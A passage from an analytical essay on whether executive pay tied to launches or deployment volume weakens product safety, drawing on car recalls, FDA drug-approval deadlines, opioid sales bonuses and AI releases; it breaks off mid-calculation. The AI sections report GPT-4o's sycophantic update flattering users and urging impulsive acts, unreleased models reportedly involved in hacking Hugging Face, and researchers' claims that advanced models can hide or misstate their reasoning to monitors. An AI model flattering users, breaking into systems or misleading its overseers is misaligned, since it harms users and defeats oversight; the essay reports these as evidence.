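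General Motors did pay for volume and launch dates elsewhere. A fifth of its performance shares for 2023 to 2025 depended on how many electric vehicles it sold in North America and whether it launched them on time, with an adjustment for launch quality. That fifth was worth $2.9 million to Barra at target. The company kept the exact targets secret because rivals could use them, so shareholders could not check how much a late or poor-quality launch would reduce her payment.

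After the crash, the board also rewarded an executive for repairing the damage. Craig Glidden, the company's head of legal affairs, received $2 million in shares when he became co-president of Cruise, and the board gave him an above-target bonus score, citing his work to rebuild trust with the public and regulators. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. Fortune (2024) reports that it cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. It did not cite the crash, though losing the California permit is unlikely to have helped. For holders of Cruise shares, the end of funding was closer to the catastrophic loss that defenders of long-dated equity have in mind than to the small dip after an ordinary car recall.

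### Tesla since the 2025 award

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's driving software in October 2024, after crashes in poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian. It opened another in October 2025, after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights or driven into the wrong lane. These incidents involved software released before shareholders voted on Elon Musk's new award in November 2025, so they can't show how the award has affected Tesla's testing. NHTSA's 2026 requests about the Cybercab don't address why Tesla chose its launch dates.

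Tesla's actions after the vote are more relevant. In October 2025 it still kept a safety driver in each robotaxi, and by July 2026 it was running driverless services in six metropolitan areas. This change is consistent with the critics' argument, because only cars without a safety driver count towards the robotaxi milestone, but it is equally consistent with other explanations. Musk had promised driverless Teslas for years before the award, and the software may have improved. No evidence yet ties a particular release to his pay. A record of what Tesla required before it removed the safety driver in each city would be better evidence, if it also showed whether Tesla relaxed those requirements after the vote.

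### What a count of recalls can hide

Individual cases can't show how often pay affects safety, because people study companies that have had accidents and rarely those with the same bonuses but no accidents. A statistical comparison of many carmakers would avoid that problem. Recalls are the obvious measure because regulators publish them, but a carmaker with many recalls may be building worse cars or may be more honest about its faults.

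The number of recalls equals the number of defects multiplied by the share that the company finds and acts on, so the total can be misleading.

| | Carmaker A | Carmaker B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious defects in cars on the road | 10 | 6 |
| Share that leads to a recall within two years | 30% | 100% |
| Recalls | 3 | 6 |
| Serious defects still on the road | 7 | 0 |

Carmaker A has half as many recalls but is far more dangerous. Pay makes the problem worse because it could affect both the number of defects and the number of recalls. An executive close to a market-value milestone has a reason to launch early, which adds defects. The same executive has a reason to put off a recall that might lower the share price, and putting it off reduces the recall count. If the two effects were equally strong, a researcher would find no relationship between pay and recalls even though the pay had made the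 cars less safe.

Recall figures can rise sharply when a company becomes more open about defects, as General Motors did in 2014. That year it admitted that some of its employees had known about a faulty ignition switch for about a decade, and it recalled roughly 30 million vehicles, many of them years old. A study that matched 2014 recalls to 2014 executive pay would have made the new management look reckless, even though the company had not suddenly started building worse cars.

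Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring how long a company takes to recall a car after the first complaints or warranty claims, since a long delay is bad on either reading. They can also assign each defect to the year the company launched the car and compare it with executives' pay at that time, and separate recalls a company starts itself from those that follow a regulator's request. These measures are imperfect because a company that investigates complaints slowly may also record them badly, but they reflect executives' decisions much more directly.

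Pay plans can also change how much a recall costs the executive. General Motors left out certain payments for the 2014 recalls when it calculated the cash-flow part of its 2023 bonus. This keeps old faults from reducing current executives' bonuses and removes one reason to delay a recall. But if executives expect the same exclusion for cars they launch themselves, they also have less to lose from launching one too soon.

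## Evidence from medicines and medical products

The most direct study of executive pay and product safety is *Throwing caution to the wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015), which tested whether companies that pay their chief executives largely in stock options have more recalls. It used records from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food, medicines and medical devices. These records are more useful than a simple count of car recalls because the FDA grades recalls by how badly the product could hurt someone, so researchers can leave out the trivial ones.

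### Stock options and recalls

*Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages* (Morgenson, 2015) describes a study in which three researchers followed 386 chief executives from 2004 to 2011. They calculated the share of each executive's total pay that came as options, valued on the day of the grant and averaged over two years, and then looked at recalls in the following year. The companies made consumer staples, such as food and drinks, or health products, such as drugs and devices. The study covered recalls of products that could cause serious harm or death, and of those that could cause a temporary or reversible illness.

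In one study, companies whose executives received more of their pay in options were more likely to have a recall the next year, and had more recalls. Neither the study's abstract nor the university's announcement, Gilroy's *Throwing caution to the wind* (2015), gives the size of the effect, so a board can't tell from them whether halving its option grants would prevent many recalls or hardly any.

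Options made less difference to long-serving executives, and hardly any to founders. Adam Wowak, the lead author, told Gilroy that chief executives usually become more cautious the longer they serve, and that founders may care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. Founders also tend to own a lot of shares already, so they lose money when a product fails.

This complicates criticism of Elon Musk's award, since he has run Tesla since 2008 and counts as one of its founders. On this evidence, he is the kind of executive whose decisions depend least on his options. The comparison is loose, though, because the study covered only options, not awards tied to deployment or awards that give the executive more votes with each milestone.

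The study also can't rule out that boards give executives options because they already want bold growth. A company that launches twenty products a year has more products to recall than one that launches two, whatever it pays its chief executive. Measuring pay before the recalls doesn't solve this, because the company may have chosen its strategy before it set the pay.

Many of these recalls have little to do with a launch decision or shortened testing, such as when a bakery recalls bread because the label didn't list nuts. The result is therefore better evidence that options make a company less careful in general than that they make it launch too soon. As with cars, the recall count would understate the harm if options also made executives slower to announce recalls.

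The study didn't examine restricted shares, although Adam Wowak thought they would give executives a more balanced view of risk. A repeat with recent data would have to include performance shares, which are now far more common than options, and would be much more useful if it also separated new products from old ones.

### What a deadline does to a release decision

A pay milestone with a deadline influences executives partly through the deadline itself. Drug regulators provide unusually good evidence on the effect of deadlines because they face them without earning a bonus for each approval.

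Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and in return the agency has agreed to review 90% of applications within a fixed time. The limit is six months for priority drugs. For other drugs it was 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997. An application that runs over can no longer count towards the target, so the agency has the most reason to hurry just before the deadline and much less afterwards. An executive has a similar incentive when a bonus depends on reaching a target by a fixed date.

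Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that under the new rules a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen roughly twelvefold. Applications from before 1992 show no such peak. When the limit for other drugs moved from 12 months to 10, approvals in the tenth month rose sharply.

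Daniel Carpenter had already linked these deadlines to safety in a 2008 study with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They reported that 14% of drugs approved close to the deadline were later withdrawn or given a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA then pointed out errors in their data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings but said the agency's records had gaps too, and he put his data online.

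KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of the 226 others, or about 13 drugs and 11 drugs. The gap is still large, but reclassifying three or four drugs would change it noticeably, which explains why the two sides argued over individual warnings.

The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease each one treats. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Withdrawals are rare, so the second number is rough.

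The most difficult drugs should run past the deadline, and Carpenter and colleagues put those drugs in the comparison group. This weakens the objection that drugs approved just before the deadline may be more dangerous only because difficult drugs use up all the time available. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens in the last stage of a review, when the agency settles the warnings on the label and the plan for managing known risks. The company has finished its trials by then, so haste is more likely to lead to a poor warning than a missed test.

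*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, economists with links to the FDA, reached a different conclusion. It compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings. The two results could both be right. The fees paid for many more reviewers, which may have improved the average review, while drugs decided just before the deadline still got a worse review.

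Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that most of the easily measured information in an FDA review did not predict later safety problems. They suspect that reviewers could not have foreseen those problems. If so, another month of review would have prevented few of them.

### Rushing without a formal deadline

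Regulators also hurry when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected thousands of approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, and found that 18.6% came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. In the United States they rose in the week before Thanksgiving but not before Lunar New Year, while in the Asian countries they rose in the week before Lunar New Year but not before Thanksgiving.

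Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs. The difference was larger in years when regulators approved a larger share of their drugs in December. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that these drugs were more novel, or that companies timed their applications to arrive during the December rush. The added danger appeared only in drugs actually approved in December, not in all drugs due for a decision that month based on when the company applied.

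Their estimate of the human cost is between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The lower figure comes from a short calculation:

- 77 December approvals a year × 1,200 reports per drug × 20% = about 18,500 extra reports
- 18,500 × 7.6% of reports that involve a death = about 1,400 deaths

This treats every extra report of a death as a death that the drug caused. Doctors and patients report suspected links, and some of those patients would have died anyway, so even the lower figure may be too high. Cohen and colleagues accept that hastier reviews could do more good than harm if regulators are normally too cautious, but they point out that nobody would choose to be less cautious only in December.

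This evidence is relevant because it shows that a deadline can lower the quality of a release decision even among people whose job is to protect patients. It is not evidence about executive pay. The FDA's reviewers didn't own shares in the drugs they approved, and Cohen and colleagues know of no country that formally judges its regulators on their output at the end of the year. An executive with a volume milestone has a financial incentive in addition to a deadline.

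They say rushed reviewers approve drugs instead of rejecting them because people can count approvals straight away, while the harm from a bad one may take years to appear, and no one gets credit for the injuries that a rejection prevented. The same reason applies to companies, which face the imbalance between deployment and testing that Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

The December result also supports the view that a goal can distort decisions even when no money is attached to it, since a public launch date alone might cause much of the same haste.

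### Companies with only one drug

Drug trials also show how willing a company is to abandon a project. A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety in a small group, Phase 2 tests effectiveness in a larger one, and Phase 3 repeats the Phase 2 test on up to several thousand patients. Only about 8% of drugs that start Phase 1 reach the market, so a sensible company abandons most of its projects.

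Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, argue that managers find this hard when they have nothing else to work on. A manager who thinks only of the company should start Phase 2 if

p × X − I ≥ A

where p is the chance that the trial succeeds, X is what the drug would then be worth, I is the cost of the trial and A is what the company could get for the drug by stopping now. Suppose p is 10%, X is $300 million, I is $25 million and A is $10 million. The left side comes to $5 million, so the company should stop. But the manager of a company with one drug may lose his job if it stops. If keeping the job is worth $6 million to him, he adds that to the left side, gets $11 million and starts the trial.

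They tested the idea on 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, comparing established companies with "early-stage" ones that had not yet brought a drug to market.

| | Established companies | Early-stage companies | Early-stage companies with large cash reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that moved from Phase 1 to Phase 2 within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Patients whose tumours shrank in Phase 2 | 12% | 6% | 4% |
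| Drugs that moved from Phase 2 to Phase 3 within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

Early-stage companies moved more drugs into Phase 2 and had worse results there. This pattern was strongest among companies with plenty of cash, presumably because they didn't have to persuade an outside investor to pay for the trial.

But reluctance to stop can't be the whole explanation. Multiplying the rates suggests that out of 100 drugs in Phase 1, the established companies took about 16 into Phase 3 and the early-stage companies about 8. If both had started with equally good drugs, the early-stage companies, being less selective, should have had at least as many successes, along with more failures. They had fewer successes, so they probably also had weaker drugs or less skill at running trials.

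Guedj and Scharfstein did not measure pay, but a bonus for starting Phase 2 would enter their formula in the same place as the job. Many drug companies now pay such a bonus.

### Bonuses for moving drugs forward

In *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025) collected data on pay at drug companies and matched it to the companies' trials. The share of companies that tied managers' pay to research goals rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. A common goal is the number of projects that advance to the next phase in a year. Companies usually set it for the whole business and then for teams and individuals. This goal is close to a volume milestone, but is based on trials instead of customers.

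When a company tied bonuses to such goals, its managers moved more of its own drugs into trials, including less promising ones. In Phase 2, its own drugs succeeded less often than those it had licensed. The bonuses had either no effect or a good effect in Phases 1 and 3.

Da Rin and colleagues attribute the difference to managers knowing more than their bosses. Before Phase 2, the research team has often seen signs that a drug won't work, while senior executives have little information. Most drugs fail in that phase, so nobody blames the team for another failure. Licensed drugs are better protected against this because the company examines them closely before buying and usually owes the seller another payment each time one advances.

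The comparison with licensed drugs strengthens the case that the bonus matters, because both kinds of drug belong to the same companies. However, companies adopted these bonuses to reverse a long decline in research productivity, so some may have introduced them just as their own drugs were getting worse. A lower success rate also doesn't necessarily mean a company made bad decisions, because one that tries more long shots will fail more often but may still discover more medicines. Da Rin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the extra trials were inefficient.

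Even so, this study comes closer than any other in the field to showing that pay tied to a count changes decisions to go ahead. The effect appears where critics would expect it, where managers know more than the people who set their pay. However, the finding concerns wasted trials, and a drug that fails in Phase 2 never reaches the market. The people at risk are the trial patients, who take a drug that its developers may have doubted.

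Share-based pay can have a similar effect. Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, studied more than 10,000 trial projects and found that companies were less likely to abandon a drug after its previous phase had run late. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in the delay cut the chance of abandonment by four percentage points, from 31%. This is surprising because a delay is not a sign that a drug is promising. To check that the delays did not reflect the quality of the drugs, Guenzel and Liu looked at delays caused by hospitals becoming crowded with other trials, and the result held.

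The effect was much stronger when the chief executive's wealth depended heavily on the share price. Guenzel and Liu think these executives fear that investors will see a cancelled project as a bad sign about the company or its chief executive. Holding shares seems to have made executives less willing to stop a project, whereas defenders of long-dated equity expect it to make them more careful. The effect was also twice as strong when the same person had been in charge since the phase began, which suggests that pride plays a part as well as money.

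Guenzel and Liu found slightly more harmful side effects in drugs that reached the market because of this extra persistence, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Some of these drugs treated rare diseases that had no other treatment.

### Bonuses for selling more after approval

Executives and sales staff can also earn more by selling an approved drug to people who shouldn't take it. The best-known example is OxyContin, an opioid painkiller that the FDA approved in 1995. *The Promotion and Marketing of OxyContin*, a 2009 article by Art Van Zee, reports that sales grew from $48 million in 1996 to almost $1.1 billion in 2000. In 2001 the drug's maker, Purdue Pharma, paid $40 million in sales bonuses. Its average sales representative earned a salary of $55,000 and a bonus of $71,500, and the largest bonuses approached $240,000.

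In 2007 a Purdue company and three of its executives pleaded guilty to charges of misbranding OxyContin, which the company had promoted as less addictive and less open to abuse than other opioids. A sales representative paid for volume had a strong incentive to repeat that claim and little incentive to ask whether a doctor was prescribing too much.

Purdue's sales bonuses were only one part of its campaign. The company also gave patients coupons for a free first supply and used prescribing records to find the doctors who already prescribed the most opioids. The bonuses went to salespeople rather than executives, so they show what volume pay can do among employees who deal directly with customers, not its effect on a chief executive, who sees total sales.

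Companies pay for such harm years later, and boards often leave those costs out when they set executives' pay. Most bonuses depend on an "adjusted" profit figure that excludes costs the board considers unusual, which can include legal settlements. In its 2020 financial year, the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen set aside $6.6 billion for opioid lawsuits and reported a net loss of about $3.4 billion. Its bonus plan used adjusted profit, which excluded the charge, and its chief executive's total pay rose. If the charge had counted, his profit-based bonus would presumably have been zero.

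Boards can defend leaving legal costs out of bonus calculations on the same grounds as General Motors' exclusion of its 2014 recall costs, that current executives shouldn't pay for old faults. One large charge can also wipe out the reward for several years of good work, and an executive whose bonus shrinks with every settlement might refuse to settle when he should. But the exclusion has the same drawback as General Motors', because the executive keeps the bonus on the extra sales and bears none of the cost of the resulting lawsuits, except through any stock he still owns.

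Investors for Opioid Accountability, a coalition of pension funds, state treasurers and religious investors formed in 2017, pressed drug makers and distributors to count legal costs when setting executive pay and to adopt stronger clawbacks. AmerisourceBergen's shareholders only narrowly approved its executive pay in March 2021. At Johnson & Johnson, which had also excluded opioid costs, shareholders rejected a 2022 proposal to count legal costs when setting bonuses.

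### What the FDA's approval changes

A drug company can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it, so bonuses can't push testing below the FDA's standard. Weak drugs mostly failed before they reached the market. This outside check probably explains why bonuses and share-based pay visibly affected which drugs companies kept testing but had little or no measurable effect on patients who later took the drugs.

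The company still designs the trials, and the choice of what to measure can make them much easier to pass. For serious diseases, the FDA grants "accelerated approval" based on a surrogate, an early sign that a drug may work, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes two cases in which that trial failed. The FDA allowed Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it slowed tumours slightly, and revoked the approval in 2011 after the drug turned out not to help women live longer. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, was on the market from 2011 until the agency withdrew it in 2023.

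Drugs that take one of the FDA's faster routes need more safety warnings and withdrawals later, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Some of that results from treating very sick people sooner, and patients with no other option may gladly accept the risk. But an executive whose pay depends on a launch milestone has a personal reason to prefer the faster route, whether or not it suits the patients.

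Disclosure rules also affect whether companies stop projects. A 2007 US law required drug companies to disclose detailed trial results, including those of failed trials. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, found that companies then suspended significantly more of their ongoing projects, mainly because they could learn from their rivals' failures. The law had this effect without changing anyone's pay. The drawback was that companies also started fewer new projects.

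The FDA has the least control over how much a drug is used once it is on sale. It approves a drug for specific patients, but US doctors may prescribe it to others, and a sales bonus rewards those prescriptions equally.

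## Evidence from software and AI products

A software company can repair its product after the sale by sending every customer a patch that replaces the faulty code, whereas a drug company that withdraws a faulty medicine can't alter the pills patients have already taken. Releasing software early with known faults can therefore be a sensible business decision even if nobody earns a bonus for it. The case against tying executive pay to deployment volume is also weaker where a company can repair a fault before it does much harm.

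### Release early, patch later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a company that can release a program early and pay to fix its faults afterwards, or release it later with fewer faults. Writing a patch costs about the same for a thousand users as for ten million, because copying it costs almost nothing. The 2006 version shows that a larger market therefore gives the company more reason to release early, with more faults, and patch later.

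A much simplified version fits on one line. Early release pays if

N × (g − h) > F

where N is the number of users, g is the profit from each user in the months the company saves, h is what the fault costs the company per user until the patch arrives, and F is the cost of writing the patch. Suppose three more months of testing would catch a fault that a $2 million patch could also fix. Each user brings in $15 over those months and costs the company $3 in refunds. The table compares the patch with a physical repair that costs $20 per customer.

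| Users | Early release, then a patch | Early release, then a $20 repair for each user |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Loses $1.4 million | Loses $0.4 million |
| 1,000,000 | Gains $10 million | Loses $8 million |

If the company has a million users, it should skip the extra testing when it can patch the fault, but not when it has to repair each product by hand. An executive with a volume milestone has a further reason to release early, because the first users count towards her award and the cost of the patch doesn't reduce that count.

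Releasing software earlier can benefit customers, even if it has more faults. Arora and colleagues found that a monopolist releases its program later and with fewer faults than would be best for society, presumably because it can't charge for the full benefit customers would get from an earlier release. When two companies compete, the one with the more valuable product releases it sooner than a monopolist would, with more faults, but also spends more on patches.

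Like Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, this one leaves out harm that the company doesn't pay for. It also assumes that a patch can fix the fault, which is often true of spreadsheet software but less often true of an AI model.

### What a patch can repair in an AI model

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct many faults within days. If a chatbot flatters people or refuses harmless questions, the developer can rewrite the model's standing instructions or restore the previous version. A fix may still come too late to prevent harm to someone who has already acted on bad medical advice.

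Some models are "open-weight", which means anyone can download the numbers that make them work. If the developer later discovers that such a model can help people build weapons, it can't recall the copies. A patch also can't help after a model has broken into another company's computers.

That last danger doesn't depend on a public launch. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A release gate applied only at public launch would have come too late to prevent these incidents.

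### Salespeople at the end of the quarter

The most direct evidence on metric-based pay in technology concerns salespeople. Companies that sell large software systems to other businesses usually pay their salespeople by commission. Drawing on his years in the industry, Kwak (2014) writes in *The Cost of Comp Plans* that the commission plan is just about the most important thing to a salesperson.

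*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studied a leading vendor whose commission rate rose as a salesperson sold more. In an invented example, such a scheme tempts a saleswoman to discount a deal to close it early. She earns 5% on her first $1 million of sales each quarter and 15% on anything above that. She has already sold $1 million this quarter, and a customer plans to spend $500,000 early in the next one. If she waits, she earns 5%, or $25,000. If she offers a 20% discount to sign now, the price falls to $400,000, but she earns 15% of it, or $60,000. She gains $35,000 while her employer loses $100,000 in revenue.

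Larkin found that salespeople at a software vendor agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close a deal. The mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue.

The study shows that people will time deals to suit a pay formula, and that this can lose their employer a lot of money. The customer gets the same software either way, and at a lower price, so the finding doesn't concern safety. An executive who brings a launch forward to reach a milestone usually can't do it by offering a discount, and may have to shorten testing instead. But she would need the cooperation of engineers and managers, who may object, while a salesperson can change a price almost alone.

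### User ratings against testers' doubts

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

OpenAI tested each update on standard sets of questions and asked specialists to spend time talking to the model. It also ran safety tests that could block a launch, though these mostly covered harm by malicious users. Finally, in an A/B test, it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people who had the old one.

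None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch a model update measured sycophancy. Before one update, some of the specialists said the model felt slightly off, but users in the A/B test liked it. The specialists' word was the only reason OpenAI had to hold the update back. It released the update because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI's update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to reward the model in training. The company believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. An A/B test that relied partly on the same ratings was unlikely to detect that the model had become more sycophantic.

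The decision fits the pattern that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, since OpenAI had numbers for users' approval but only an impression from its testers. However, OpenAI's account doesn't mention a bonus, a deadline or anyone's pay. The case is good evidence that a user metric can outweigh a warning when a company decides whether to release a product, but it suggests that this can happen without pay tied to deployment volume.

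OpenAI fixed the fault quickly, changing the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and starting a return to the old version on Monday that took about 24 hours. But it had released the new version to everyone in only two days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. If the company had given the update to 1% of them for the first week, it would still have had about five million users to learn from.

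Afterwards OpenAI said it would block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, even if the A/B results were good and the evidence against the model was hard to quantify. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers. These changes strengthen the checks before release but don't change anyone's pay.

### Shorter tests and a target for daily users

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, instead of the months it once allowed. One person who had tested the earlier GPT-4 said testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

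Shorter testing doesn't always reduce safety, because automated tests can put more questions to a model in an afternoon than people could in a month. But automated tests are less likely than people to find an ability that nobody has thought to test for, which is the kind of discovery the GPT-4 tester was describing.

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the head of ChatGPT had responded to strong competition by setting staff a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This resembles a volume milestone, but it was a goal for the company, and no published contract links an OpenAI executive's pay to daily users. Staff who own shares would benefit from growth anyway, as shareholders at any company would.

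These reports show commercial pressure at OpenAI and less time for testing. They don't show that the user goal shortened the tests, which took place months before that goal, or that executives were responding to their own pay.

### What Anthropic's founders are paid for

Much more is public about pay at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because it has just sold shares to the public. It priced them at $83 on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

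Anthropic discloses pay for only two of its seven founders, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. KSL's *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year* puts Dario in the middle ranks of technology executives for 2025. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that each sibling now has a salary of $1.4 million and received larger grants in 2026, of about 1.4 million options and 2.9 million restricted shares. At $83 each, each sibling's restricted shares are worth about $244 million.

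The Amodeis receive these shares in quarterly instalments over several years if Anthropic goes public and they continue to work there. Gerut describes no condition about users, revenue, market value or safety. The number of Claude users therefore affects what the shares are worth but not how many the Amodeis receive. The public offering condition resembles the one in Dan Ammann's award at Cruise, but it matters less because the restricted shares are only about 1% of what each founder owns.

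Most of the founders' wealth is in shares they already hold. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, gives each founder about 240 million shares, worth nearly $20 billion at $83 a share. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion each, which did not reflect a funding round then under discussion. The difference of about $16 billion per founder is many times the value of the Amodeis' 2026 grants.

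The founders have all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The table shows how this changes what each founder could lose. It uses the average fall of 5.25% that Hendricks and Singhal found after a launch delay, and the 40% loss from a serious failure in the earlier launch-or-wait example.

| | Whole stake | The 20% a founder would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Value at $83 a share | $19.9 billion | $4.0 billion |
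| Loss if a delay lowers the price by 5.25% | $1.05 billion | $0.21 billion |
| Loss if a serious failure lowers it by 40% | $8.0 billion | $1.6 billion |

The pledge shrinks both losses by the same proportion, so it doesn't make waiting more attractive relative to launching. It may still help, because someone with less money at stake may give more weight to her conscience. But a founder who cares about the causes she has promised to support will also want the donated shares to be valuable, and may find it easier to justify launching early for the sake of those causes. The pledges also aren't legally binding.

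Control of the company may matter more to Anthropic's founders than money, as it seems to for Musk. Unlike him, they don't have to reach any target to get their votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company the founders own holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single share with no claim on profits, while a trust elects most of the directors. A founder therefore doesn't gain votes by launching sooner, or lose them by giving her shares away.

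### Pressure that comes from outside pay

Anthropic's financing also gives it reasons to grow. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. This resembles SoftBank's condition for investing in Cruise, and the money again goes to the company rather than its executives. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing.

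The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that rate, the leases would take all its revenue for more than six years, so the company has to keep growing to afford them. Revenue grew 45% from the previous quarter, which disappointed investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates from prediction markets that the news lowered Anthropic's value by about 4%. A fall of that size costs each founder about $800 million at the offering price.

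Mowshowitz also thinks the filing understates Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By his reading, the company would let outside evaluators work inside it whether or not its rivals did, but it supports slowing the development of the most powerful models only if the rest of the industry does the same. It also expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. A prospectus is written for investors, so it may understate how much the company would give up. Even so, a chief executive on a fixed salary would face the same leases and rivals.

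### What OpenAI has not disclosed

CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026. The public therefore can't check whether its executives' pay depends on users, revenue, market value or safety. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he owned no equity in the company. If he still owned none in 2025, then in the GPT-4o decision a user metric outweighed a warning at a company whose chief executive held no shares. His statement is too old to establish what he earns now.

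Altman has since ruled out a public offering in 2026, citing the work OpenAI had to do on safety and alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). But in June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had reported that he was holding out for a higher valuation. By December OpenAI had lowered its targets for a private fundraising because investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. The IPO delay is weak evidence of caution about products, since a company can postpone selling shares and still release models on schedule.

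### Models that companies held back

Altman's decision in July 2025 to postpone OpenAI's open-weight model for more safety tests is better evidence of restraint. He pointed out that the company could not take the weights back after release. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, so the delay lasted weeks rather than months. Altman's reason fits the release-and-patch model, since a company has more to gain from testing a product first if it can't patch it later.

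The models that Anthropic and OpenAI have kept back in 2026 are a more important test. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies told Mills that both have models far more powerful than any they have released, and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Some staff think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another debate is over whether to keep future models for internal use only.

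OpenAI and Anthropic both appear to be giving up sales, which counts against the claim that executives with a lot of equity will always launch. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security.

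But some of the employees fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are. Mills's sources are anonymous, and she doesn't report what any executive would earn from a release. It is also hard to distinguish a company that has decided to wait from one whose product isn't ready, as with Tesla's safety drivers in 2025.

A company can use an unreleased model to do research and write software, and Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Investors may also value the company more highly because of what the model achieves. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. A volume milestone would pay an executive nothing for such a model until customers could use it, while a market-value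 milestone could pay out straight away. An executive with a market-value award may be content to delay the launch but have little reason to delay training or internal use.

### Rare disasters and frequent releases

The tendency to favour whatever is easy to count seems to carry over from drug trials to AI launches. Unlike a new drug, OpenAI's GPT-4o update didn't need a regulator's approval, so the effects of this bias could reach customers without that check.

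Safety is also harder to measure in an AI model than in a car. Volkswagen's diesels passed their emissions test because engineers had written software to recognise it. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models can hide their reasoning, or write a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them, without being programmed to. Extra testing may therefore add less to the safety margin of a model than to that of a car. An executive could reasonably doubt that another three months of testing would tell her much, and she would have a financial reason to act on that doubt if a launch also raised her pay.

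The share-price studies are a poor guide to the worst AI failures, because they measured ordinary recalls. Suppose each new model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would destroy its developer, and a few more months of testing would remove the risk. Suppose also that the developer is worth $1.5 trillion, its chief executive owns $20 billion of the shares, and the delay would permanently lower the share price by 0.5%.

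- Cost to her of waiting: 0.5% × $20 billion = $100 million
- Benefit to her of waiting: 0.1% × $20 billion = $20 million

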